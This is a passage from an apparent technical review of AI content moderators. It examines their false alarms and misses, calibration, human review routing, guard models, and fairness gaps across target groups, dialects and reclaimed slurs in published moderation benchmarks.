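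Hu also treats the benchmarks' labels as correct. As a check, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 items from six of the benchmarks, and their kappas with the existing labels were 0.89 and 0.87. But on the 25 Aegis items, the two models agreed much more with each other (0.91) than with the labels (0.68 and 0.61). Either some Aegis labels are doubtful or the two models share a different standard. For ToxiGen, Hu dropped every statement that people had rated in the middle of the toxicity scale, which removed many of the contested cases discussed in the previous section.

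### Error direction

Hu uses the term "error direction" for the balance between a model's false alarms and its misses. The results for the general-purpose and reference models are below.

| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (reference) | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (reference) | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |
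| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reference) | 81.5% | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Gemma and GPT-4.1-mini differ in accuracy by only two points, but Gemma flags more than a quarter of benign items, while GPT-4.1-mini misses a quarter of harmful ones. The most extreme models are Llama, which flags 85 percent of benign items, and OLMo, which misses 54 percent of harmful ones, but their accuracies differ by 14 points, so accuracy does distinguish them.

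In ToxiGen, for example, Llama and Mistral wrongly flagged a person's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo wrongly let through a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Hu gives no error rates by target group, so readers can't tell from the averages whether some groups receive more false flags than others.

The directions were stable when Hu changed the random seed or left out any one benchmark, but much less stable when Hu changed the prompt. The models answered by choosing between option A, flag, and option B, don't flag. When Hu swapped the letters in a test on three benchmarks, Llama's average false-alarm rate fell from 88 percent to 37 percent. On Ethics, the share of harmful items that OLMo missed fell from 80 percent to 2 percent, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3 percent to 73 percent. Much of these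 two models' apparent strictness or leniency may be a preference for one letter. Operators should therefore test a moderator with the exact prompt they will use.

### Different rankings or different cut-offs

Two moderators can err in opposite directions because they rank posts differently, or because they rank posts equally well but start flagging at different harm scores. A measure called AUROC helps to distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on where the operator sets the cut-off for a flag. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful post gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

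Two models can have similar accuracy when one flags too many posts and the other too few, as Mazzoni and Failla (2026) report for Jev and Laya in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. "System one" models read a post and instructions as a language model does, but return a choice, a probability or a score instead of generating text. On 14,123 HateXplain posts labelled offensive or normal, Jev was 59.8 percent accurate and Laya 59.6 percent. Jev caught 90.7 percent of the offensive posts, while Laya caught 6.1 percent. The published precision figures imply that Jev also flagged about 63 percent of the normal posts and Laya about 2 percent. Both models were only slightly more accurate than flagging nothing, which would have scored 58 percent.

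On OLID, a dataset of tweets, their accuracies were again close, at 74.4 and 72.6 percent. Jev again caught more of the offensive posts, 75.8 percent against 43.0. When the researchers asked for probabilities instead of choices, the AUROC was 0.789 for Jev and 0.800 for Laya. The two models ranked the tweets about equally well, so the gap in recall probably comes mostly from their different cut-offs for calling a tweet offensive. On HateXplain, the AUROC was 0.749 for Jev and 0.604 for Laya. A lower cut-off would let Laya catch more offensive posts there, but Laya would still separate them from normal posts less reliably than Jev does.

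Hu concludes that the choice of model determines the mix of false alarms and misses. This is true if the operator accepts each model's default answer, as Hu does in the comparison. An operator who can see the probabilities can require a probability of, say, 90 percent before flagging content, which lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate. *FlexGuard* (2026) proposes a continuous risk score for this purpose, because moderation models built to give a yes-or-no answer adapt poorly when a platform becomes stricter or more lenient.

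Added context can also change which kind of error a model tends to make. When Mazzoni and Failla gave Laya five similar HateXplain posts with their labels, its recall rose from 6.1 to 71.4 percent and its false-alarm rate rose from about 2 to about 55 percent, but its accuracy fell by only 3.6 points. A persona prompt can likewise raise recall while lowering precision, as a later section describes.

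### When harmful posts are rare

On Hu's balanced test, GPT-5.4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini. Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and each model has the same error rates there as on the test.

| | False flags | Misses | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.097 × 99,000 = 9,603 | 0.194 × 1,000 = 194 | 9,797 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.057 × 99,000 = 5,643 | 0.249 × 1,000 = 249 | 5,892 |

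The order reverses because benign posts here outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so the false-alarm rate determines nearly all of the total errors, whereas the balanced test weights the two error rates equally. With these rates, GPT-5.4-mini would make fewer errors only if more than about 42 percent of posts were harmful. Its lead on the balanced test was only about 13 items out of 1,400, which could easily be chance.

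The total counts all errors equally. GPT-5.4-mini catches 55 more harmful posts and wrongly flags 3,960 more benign ones, so it is the better choice if a miss is at least 72 times as bad as a false flag. That ratio might be reasonable for credible threats of violence, but hardly for rudeness. If the two errors were equally bad, flagging nothing would again be best, with only 1,000 errors.

Hu's formula for the average cost per post has the same implication. It is

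R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is the share of posts that are harmful and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false flag. When the errors cost the same and at most 5 percent of posts are harmful, OLMo is the cheapest of the six general-purpose models, although it misses more than half of the harmful posts. A moderator that flagged nothing would be cheaper still. An operator therefore needs a realistic value for λ before using the formula to choose a model.

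The example also applies error rates from benchmark items to ordinary posts, which probably makes its totals of 9,800 and 5,900 errors too high. Many of the benign benchmark items were chosen to look harmful, while most ordinary posts don't look harmful. On the random Bluesky posts, the precision and recall that Majumdar and colleagues report for four newer models imply false-alarm rates of roughly 1.5 to 3.5 percent, well below those in the example. But GPT-4.1-mini would still make fewer errors if both false-alarm rates in the example were a tenth as large.

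Results on Bluesky posts also show that a test made up mostly of harmful content can hide differences between models. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky's service had already labelled, Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 all had an F1 of 0.92. People judged 84 percent of those posts unsafe, so a model that flagged every post would score 0.91. On randomly selected posts, F1 ranged from 0.41 for GPT-5.6 to 0.60 for Gemini 3.5.

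### Confidence and calibration

Hu measured each model's confidence in two ways. One was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose, and the other was a score from 1 to 10 that it wrote with its answer.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. As Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, define it, researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

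ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 600 verdicts at 95 percent confidence, of which 85 percent are right, and 400 at 70 percent confidence, of which 65 percent are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

OLMo has the lowest ECE of the five ranked models, 0.127, but also the highest miss rate. This is possible because ECE measures only how closely confidence matches accuracy. A moderator that let every post through with 50 percent confidence would be right half the time on a balanced test, so its ECE would be 0 and its miss rate 100 percent.

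Pooling harmful and benign items also makes OLMo look better calibrated than it is. Its ECE is 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones. If it were overconfident on both, the pooled ECE should be near their average, 0.187. Instead, it is close to half their difference, 0.124. This suggests that OLMo is far too confident on harmful items and slightly underconfident on benign ones, so the errors partly cancel. Llama is poorly calibrated on benign items instead, with an ECE of 0.730, compared with 0.030 on harmful ones.

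All six general-purpose models were overconfident overall. A standard remedy is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found to be often the most effective method as well as the simplest. Let z be the difference between the model's raw scores for "flag" and "don't flag". The probability of a flag becomes

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z/T)).

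The temperature T is a single number that researchers fit on labelled examples. A T greater than 1 moves every probability towards 50 percent. For Llama the best T was 9.0, which lowers a confidence of 99.9 percent to about 68 percent.

Temperature scaling doesn't change any verdicts. The model flags a post when z is positive, and dividing z by a positive number never changes its sign. The scaling also keeps the posts in the same order of confidence, because it divides every z by the same number.

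| Model | ECE before | Best T | ECE after | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 5.9 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.169 | 6.2 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.194 | 8.1 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.198 | 5.7 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.125 | 2.7 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

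(The ECE figures in the table come from items that Hu held back from the fitting, so they differ slightly from the pooled ones.)

A temperature fitted on a balanced test won't give correct probabilities on a platform where harm is rare. Suppose half of the test items are harmful, and 80 percent of the items that a model flags with 80 percent confidence are harmful. The odds that such a flag is right are then 4 to 1. If only 1 percent of posts were harmful, the odds would fall to 4 to 99, and only about 4 percent of these flags would be right. An operator has to fit the temperature on a sample of its own posts or correct the probabilities for the platform's rate of harmful content.

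### Sending doubtful posts to a person

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines two measures that apply to a system that passes its doubtful cases to people. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides automatically, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. As people review more of the least confident verdicts, risk falls if the system's confidence is useful but stays flat if it is useless, because the remaining cases are then no easier than average.

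The last two columns of the table above give two points on each curve. If people review the half of the posts on which Gemma is less confident, its error rate falls from 17.3 percent on all posts to 8.4 percent on the rest. Gemma's less confident half contains about 76 percent of its errors, but OLMo's contains only about 62 percent, and a random half would contain 50 percent. OLMo's good calibration score therefore doesn't make it a good choice for this system. Temperature scaling can't help, because it doesn't change the order of the posts by confidence.

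No large platform could have people review half of its posts. If reviewers checked a fifth of the posts and were always right, they would find about 42 percent of Gemma's errors and 28 percent of OLMo's.

The written confidence scores were better calibrated than the token probabilities for every model, but they were worse at identifying errors. For OLMo, they lowered the expected calibration error from 0.127 to 0.040, while the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, rose from 0.246 to 0.305. An operator choosing between the two signals should therefore use the token probabilities to pick posts for review.

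The system one models differ even more in how useful their confidence is. Mazzoni and Failla looked at verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.8 on a text version of the Bluesky benchmark, in which captions replaced the images. Jev gave 72 percent of its verdicts with that much confidence, and 94.3 percent of those were right, compared with 86.7 percent of all its verdicts. Laya's confident verdicts were slightly less accurate than its verdicts overall, with 63.4 percent right compared with 66.0 percent.

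A separate model can also learn to predict a moderator's errors. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) used a simple regression to estimate whether each of an LLM moderator's verdicts was right. The regression used the moderator's token probabilities, its written confidence and two special answers, one for too little evidence and one for an unclear policy. These answers could help route cases, since a senior reviewer can look for missing context but an unclear policy needs rewriting.

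On a dataset of English texts, the best rule based on token probabilities alone sent 331 of about 900 GPT-4o-mini verdicts to people for review, and the learned predictor sent 148. The paper reports a cost of $132 for the rule and $38 for the predictor, compared with $127 for trusting every verdict. But its cost formula counts the saving from a caught error twice, because it leaves the error out of the total and then also subtracts its cost. If the saving is counted once, the published figures imply a total of roughly $125 for the predictor, about the same as trusting every verdict, and well over $200 for the rule.

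The savings vanish because the researchers set the cost of a review at 64 percent of the cost of an error. A review is then worth its cost only if the verdict has at least a 64 percent chance of being wrong. Where errors cost much more than reviews, better predictions could still save a lot. The predictor was also less consistent on a second dataset of videos in 12 languages. Compared with the best rule based on token probabilities, it ranked errors better for three of the nine moderators, slightly worse for five and much worse for one.

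### Guards and general-purpose models

Hu compared the guards with the six general-purpose models on six benchmarks, leaving out Ethics because the guards are not designed to make moral judgements.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
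| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

All four guards raise fewer false alarms and are better calibrated than the average general-purpose model. However, Llama raises the general models' average false-alarm rate, which makes the guards look better by comparison. Without Llama, that rate is about 23 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo do better than the Aegis guard. WildGuard and Aegis also trained on data that overlap with the benchmarks of the same names, so they may do less well on new material.

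Llama Guard and ShieldGemma miss far more harmful items than the average general-purpose model. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, while BeaverTails has 14, and ShieldGemma misses most of the harmful items in that benchmark. When a guard doesn't flag a kind of harm that its policy leaves out, the benchmark counts a miss even though the guard followed its policy. A platform could face the same mismatch if it used a guard without checking that the guard's categories match the platform's own rules.

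Being better calibrated than the general-purpose models is also a low standard. In an earlier test of nine guards on 12 benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found that even the best had an average ECE above 0.11, and that several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90 percent confidence. Calibration was worse on prompts designed to get around safety rules. WildGuard classified these prompts with an F1 of 92.8 percent, but its ECE on them was 0.349.

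On Bluesky, guards raised more false alarms than general-purpose models, the opposite of Hu's result. Majumdar and colleagues tested models on 1,000 posts by verified organisations, none of which people had judged unsafe. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3 percent of these posts using its own categories and 4.5 percent using Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model it was built from, flagged 2.0 percent. Shieldstral, a guard built to follow any policy the operator supplies, flagged 7.3 percent, while the general model Mistral flagged 1.6 percent.

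The difference in material may explain part of this conflict. Most of Hu's benchmarks consist of prompts and replies from chatbot conversations, the kind of text that developers train guards on, while Bluesky posts often combine text with images. The instructions also differed. Hu gave general-purpose models one standard instruction for all the benchmarks, whereas the Bluesky study gave its models the platform's full policy, and adding detailed rules roughly halved how often models flagged posts. The two studies also tested different guards and models. Testing the same ones under the same policy on both kinds of material would separate these explanations.

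## Does a model apply the same threshold to every group?

The error rates in the previous section are averages over all target groups, which can hide gaps between groups, as the 1,000-post example showed. If a model misses a larger share of hateful posts about women than about Muslims, it may have a higher threshold for women, meaning a post about them has to be more hateful before the model flags it. Or the test's hateful posts about women may have been subtler. These explanations call for different remedies, and the usual error rates don't show which one applies.

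### Error gaps and swap tests

The simplest fairness measures are gaps in error rates. Researchers sort the test posts by target group, compute the false-alarm rate and the miss rate for each group, and compare them. High false-alarm rates mostly hurt people who write harmless posts about a group, who are often its own members, while high miss rates hurt the people whom the posts attack. Equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups. Predictive parity requires equal precision, so that a flag is equally likely to be right whichever group the post is about.

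A swap test controls for differences between the posts. Researchers change only the group that a sentence names and check whether the model's verdict changes. The flip share is the share of sentences whose verdict changes. Each extra group the researchers try is another chance for the verdict to change, so flip shares from different studies are hard to compare. The flip share also doesn't show which group the model treats differently. The test assumes that the swap doesn't change the rest of the sentence's meaning, which isn't always true.

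### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts about group A, 200 of them harmful, and 1,000 posts about group B, 100 of them harmful. The moderator misses 20 percent of the harmful posts in each group. The table shows two ways the moderator could treat group B.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 200 | 100 | 100 |
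| True flags | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| False flags | 40 | 45 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Precision | 80% | 64% | 80% |

If the model has the same error rates for both groups, 36 percent of its flags on posts about group B are wrong, compared with 20 percent for group A. If it instead has the same precision for both groups, a harmless post about group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one about group B.

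No amount of tuning removes the conflict. Let p be the share of a group's posts that are harmful and P the moderator's precision. For every true flag there are (1 − P) ÷ P false ones. Counting the true flags and dividing the false ones by the number of benign posts gives

false-alarm rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − P) ÷ P × (1 − miss rate).

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derived this equation for software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different values of p, their false-alarm rates must differ. The exception usually given is a perfect classifier, but the moderator only needs to make no false flags, because then P is 1 and both false-alarm rates are 0.

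Equal precision is still compatible with equal miss rates, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out, but the false-alarm rates then have to differ, as in the last column. Which measure to give up depends on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that triggers a second look, and equal false-alarm rates for a decision to detain someone. By the same reasoning, a platform should worry more about unequal misses if it sends flagged posts to reviewers, and more about unequal false alarms if it deletes them automatically.

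### Five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. Their four datasets included Civil Comments, which has long, mostly explicit comments, and ToxiGen, whose hateful statements are mostly implicit.

| Service | False alarms, Civil Comments | Misses, Civil Comments | False alarms, ToxiGen | Misses, ToxiGen |
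|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

(OpenAI's published accuracy on ToxiGen implies a miss rate of about 54 percent, so the 33.2 is probably a mistake.)

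Some groups had extreme results that the averages don't show. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were benign, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. Microsoft's service had particular trouble detecting hate against Asian and Latino people. The researchers report that posts about women received the most accurate moderation, but on ToxiGen, OpenAI's service ranked posts about women less accurately than posts about any of the other seven groups.

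Each group's test posts were half hateful and half benign. This makes groups easier to compare but hides the conflict described above. In a balanced test, the moderator in the example would have a precision of 94 percent for both groups, and the gap in precision, 80 versus 64 percent, would appear only on the platform.

In a swap test, the researchers replaced 34 neutral words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding dominant group and compared the services' hate scores. Most of the words for marginalised groups raised the score. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to take a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above a cut-off of 0.5. Words for Latino people mostly lowered the score. The differences were larger in harmless sentences, because the score of an already hateful sentence has little room to rise.

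A likely cause is the data that such services learn from. In HateXplain, 85 percent of the sentences containing one of these neutral words were labelled hate speech. A classifier trained on similar data can lower its error rate by treating the word itself as a sign of hate speech, which makes it more likely to flag ordinary posts by and about the group.

The swap test results didn't always match the error gaps. Google's service raised many false alarms on posts about Muslims, but swapping in words for Muslims had little effect on its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that other words in those posts, such as "Islam", caused the false alarms.

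Two readers checked a sample of about 2,000 errors. Between 6 and 9 percent of each service's false flags fell on counter-speech, meaning posts that answer or challenge hate. But the readers thought that 2 to 13 percent of the supposed false flags were on hateful posts and that 7 to 12 percent of the supposed misses were harmless, so gaps of a few points between groups could come from errors in the labels. The services may also have changed since 2024.

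### The same insults for 125 groups

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built a much larger swap test. They combined insults, calls to action and the names of 125 groups to make 7,668 hateful sentences about each group, then added positive and neutral sentences for a total of more than 1.3 million. They gave the sentences to seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI, Mistral and Google, and the general-purpose models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, all since superseded.

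The average hate score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. It ranged from 0.42 to 0.94 for sentences about "woke people" and from 0.59 to 0.97 for sentences about Christians. These ranges overstate the disagreement because the same score can mean different things in different systems. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above 0.40, and Mistral's anything above 0.629.

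Comparing groups within the same set of systems avoids part of this problem. Averaged over all seven systems, the same insults scored 0.82 when they targeted a sexual orientation, 0.79 for race, 0.77 for gender, 0.58 for class and 0.56 for level of education. Whether this is unfair depends on the policy. A policy that protects religion and race but not education requires a moderator to treat the same insult differently according to its target, so a fair test compares groups that the policy protects equally.

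Fasching and Lelkes also estimated the score at which each model switches from not flagging to flagging a post about a given group. For Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. A model can therefore give posts about two groups the same score but flag only one of them, so an operator who sets one cut-off on the score won't reproduce the model's own verdicts for every group. The lowest estimates are less trustworthy. For the worst anti-Black slur, Claude's switching point was effectively zero, but Claude gave those sentences an average score of 1.0, the maximum. With almost no low scores in the data, the method can't locate the point at which Claude would stop flagging.

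The positive sentences produced the largest disagreements. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to praise of Ku Klux Klan members and white nationalists, while OpenAI's gave 0.03 and 0.02. The researchers count the high scores as false positives, but many platforms forbid praise of hate groups, and under such a rule OpenAI's low scores would be the errors. For sentences that called people by a racial slur and then praised them, Claude's scores ran from 0.86 to nearly 1, and OpenAI's from 0.02 to 0.14. Which scores are correct again depends on the rule, in this case whether it bans the slur itself or only hostility.

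### Swapping the group and comparing the reasons

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested whether a model's stated reasons change with the group named in a sentence. They selected 421 templates from HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences, that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of the templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. In September 2026 they ran the sentences through four current models from Chinese companies, prompting each one for a verdict, a confidence score and a brief reason.

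On the full suite, all four models had at least 95 percent balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on hateful items and their accuracy on non-hateful items. But swapping the group changed the verdict on 10.5 percent of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2 percent for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9 percent for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

Wang and Song computed each group's excess error to find out which groups were responsible. For every template, they subtracted the average error for the other six groups from the group's own error, then averaged the differences over the templates. The excess miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points in Hy4, 4.4 in DeepSeek and 1.6 in GLM. Hy4 also had an excess miss rate of 2.9 points for immigrants. No other group had a clear excess in any model. A platform using Hy4 could therefore report high accuracy and still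 miss many insults to women that it would catch if they were about Muslims.

The models explained these misses by treating the hatred as personal. Hy4 let "I really can't stand women like you" pass as dislike of a specific individual, but flagged the same sentence about trans people as hostility to a group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women and caught another. When Hy4 correctly flagged the other versions of these templates, it gave a personal reading only 4 percent of the time. These counts come from matching text patterns automatically in the models' stated reasons, which may not be what produced the verdicts.

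The models' reading of some sentences has some merit. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while a speaker who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention the trait, which makes it more likely to be the motive. The swap therefore changes more than the group. But this can't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which refers to no individual. The models also apply the distinction between attacking an individual and attacking a group inconsistently. All four flagged some abuse of individuals that involved no protected group, including "She should be killed", which HateCheck labels non-hateful for that reason. If a model flags this sentence but doesn't flag a threat to murder "that woman" because it concerns one person, it isn't following its stated rule.

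Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't clearly reduce the excess miss rate for women. It fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's explanations for passing 13 statements it had previously caught cite that omission. An operator who adds a list of protected groups should therefore check whether the model misses more hate speech against groups the list omits.

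The models' false-alarm gaps came mainly from which sentences the benchmark contained. GLM flagged 10.4 percent of the non-hateful statements about Black people and no more than 3.6 percent for any other group. Of its 13 false flags on statements about Black people, 8 were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, barely distinguishable from zero. The miss gap for women, however, remained when the sentences were the same.

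### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Tests that swap the name of the target group can't detect bias against the way a group writes. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes several earlier studies of this bias. A 2019 study by Sap and others found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were written in African American English. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them. In another study, a widely used toxicity scorer rated the accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

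These studies tested classifiers that are older and smaller than current language models. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports a similar result for toxic-bert, another small classifier, which gave African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high as standard American English on average, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying scores, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.0088 is also a factor of 8.8, and no operator would set a cut-off low enough for that rise to affect moderation decisions.

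There is less direct evidence about language models, but it supports the same conclusion. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added the speaker's ethnicity to posts, either stated explicitly or hinted at through dialect, and found that four language models changed some of their hate speech verdicts. How often this happened depended on the ethnicity, how it was indicated and the size of the model. Such bias could enter during training, and better instructions to the moderator would not undo that. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that filters that select training text remove African American English disproportionately, and that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are about 4 percentage points less accurate on text in that dialect.

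Reclaimed slurs are even harder to judge, because the right decision often depends on whether the writer belongs to the group, and a moderator that receives only the text has to guess. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) uses two prompts, one of which defines reclaimed and derogatory use and instructs the model to assume that the author belongs to the community. The same prompt adds that members can use a slur to demean one another. A platform can't assume membership for every post, because outsiders would then be free to use the slur.

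Even members of the group may disagree about the right verdict. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), annotators from the communities concerned judged whether a slur was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech. The two answers can differ because someone may dislike a use of the word but not want software to police it. The paper concludes that attitudes vary within these communities and that automated moderation doesn't capture this variation. A single false-alarm rate for reclaimed slurs therefore favors the judgments of some of the people moderation is meant to protect over those of others.

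### A repair that equalises the scores

*When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes FairToT, a method that asks the model to even out unequal scores, without retraining it. FairToT replaces the group named in a sentence with a placeholder, then with a series of different groups, and asks the model how likely each version is to be implicit hate. A group's sensitivity is the difference between its score and the placeholder's.

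Two indicators summarize the results. Sentence Fairness Variance, or SFV, is the variance of the sensitivities across groups within one sentence, averaged over the sentences. Entity Fairness Dispersion, or EFD, is the variance of one group's sensitivity across sentences, averaged over the groups. Only SFV can detect a bias that is the same in every sentence. For example, if a model added 0.3 to its score for every sentence about Muslims, its sensitivity to Muslims would never vary, so its EFD for Muslims would be 0.

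FairToT combines the two into a risk score. When the score reaches 0.35, it is supposed to prompt the model again with all the versions of the sentence and tell it to ignore which group each one names. In the paper's example, a model scores a sentence 0.88 when it names Black people, 0.69 when it names white people and 0.82 when it names immigrants. After the second prompt, the scores are 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73.

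On a dataset of tweets from extremist groups, the repair reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's SFV from 0.11–0.12 to about 0.0001 or less. However, the repair prompt includes instructions to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other and to add offsets of −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in turn. Those three offsets have a variance of 0.000067, and most of the repaired SFVs are close to that number. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the models followed the instructions, rather than that they became fairer.

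It also doesn't show that the new scores are any better. Every test sentence was implicit hate, and Ren and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so a model that scored every sentence 0.5 would have had a perfect SFV. The trigger for repair is also doubtful, because the paper's own example wouldn't have set it off. The example's original scores have a variance of only 0.006, and even with the highest EFD that the paper reports before repair, the risk score would be about 0.13, far below the required 0.35. The two indicators are a reasonable way to detect uneven scores, but a repair should also be tested for whether it keeps harmless and hateful posts apart.

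### Separating the post, the question and the rater

Swap tests compare a model with itself. To compare its thresholds with people's on real posts, researchers must separate how hateful a post is from how readily each rater calls it hateful. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) does this with a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing, where examiners differ in how strictly they mark.

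The data come from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as what its sentiment was, how respectful it was, and whether it dehumanized a group or called for violence or genocide. The last question was whether the comment was hate speech. Most questions had five possible answers.

The Rasch model describes a rater's choice between two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". The logarithm of the odds of choosing the more hateful one is

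log odds = θ − δ − α − τ,

where θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question (calling for genocide is harder to endorse than being disrespectful), α the rater's threshold and τ the extra step from one answer to the next. Many people answered the same questions about the same comments, which lets the software separate the terms. If everybody gives a comment hateful answers, its θ is high. If one rater gives more hateful answers than others do on the same comments, that rater's α is low.

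Sachdeva and Boudol call α "severity", in the sense used in educational testing, where a severe examiner rarely gives high marks. A severe rater here is reluctant to call a comment hateful, so a moderator with high severity flags fewer comments and would usually be called lenient.

They fixed θ and δ at the values estimated from the human answers, then estimated α for each language model on 70 comments that more than 200 people had rated. The nine main models were all released by spring 2026, and newer ones have since replaced several of them.

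| Model | Threshold α | Odds of the more hateful answer, relative to α = 0 | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.2 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.3 | 57.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.5 | 41.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.5 | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.6 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.7 | 51.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 2.0 | 38.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 2.1 | 33.3 |
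| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 3.6 | 14.5 |

All nine models had lower thresholds than the median human, so they rated content as hateful more readily. When a rater with an α of 0 is equally likely to choose either of two answers, GPT-5.4 would choose the one that rates the content as more hateful about 54 percent of the time, and Llama about 78 percent. The differences are moderate, and half of the human annotators are also below the median.

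More capable models were closer to the human median. Across a larger set of 33 models, the correlation between α and a general capability index was 0.52, so capability statistically accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in thresholds. The cause is unclear. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that capable models may judge nuance better, but also that the correlation may reflect the spread of reasoning models and changes in the later stages of training. Models from the same company can differ a lot, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS do.

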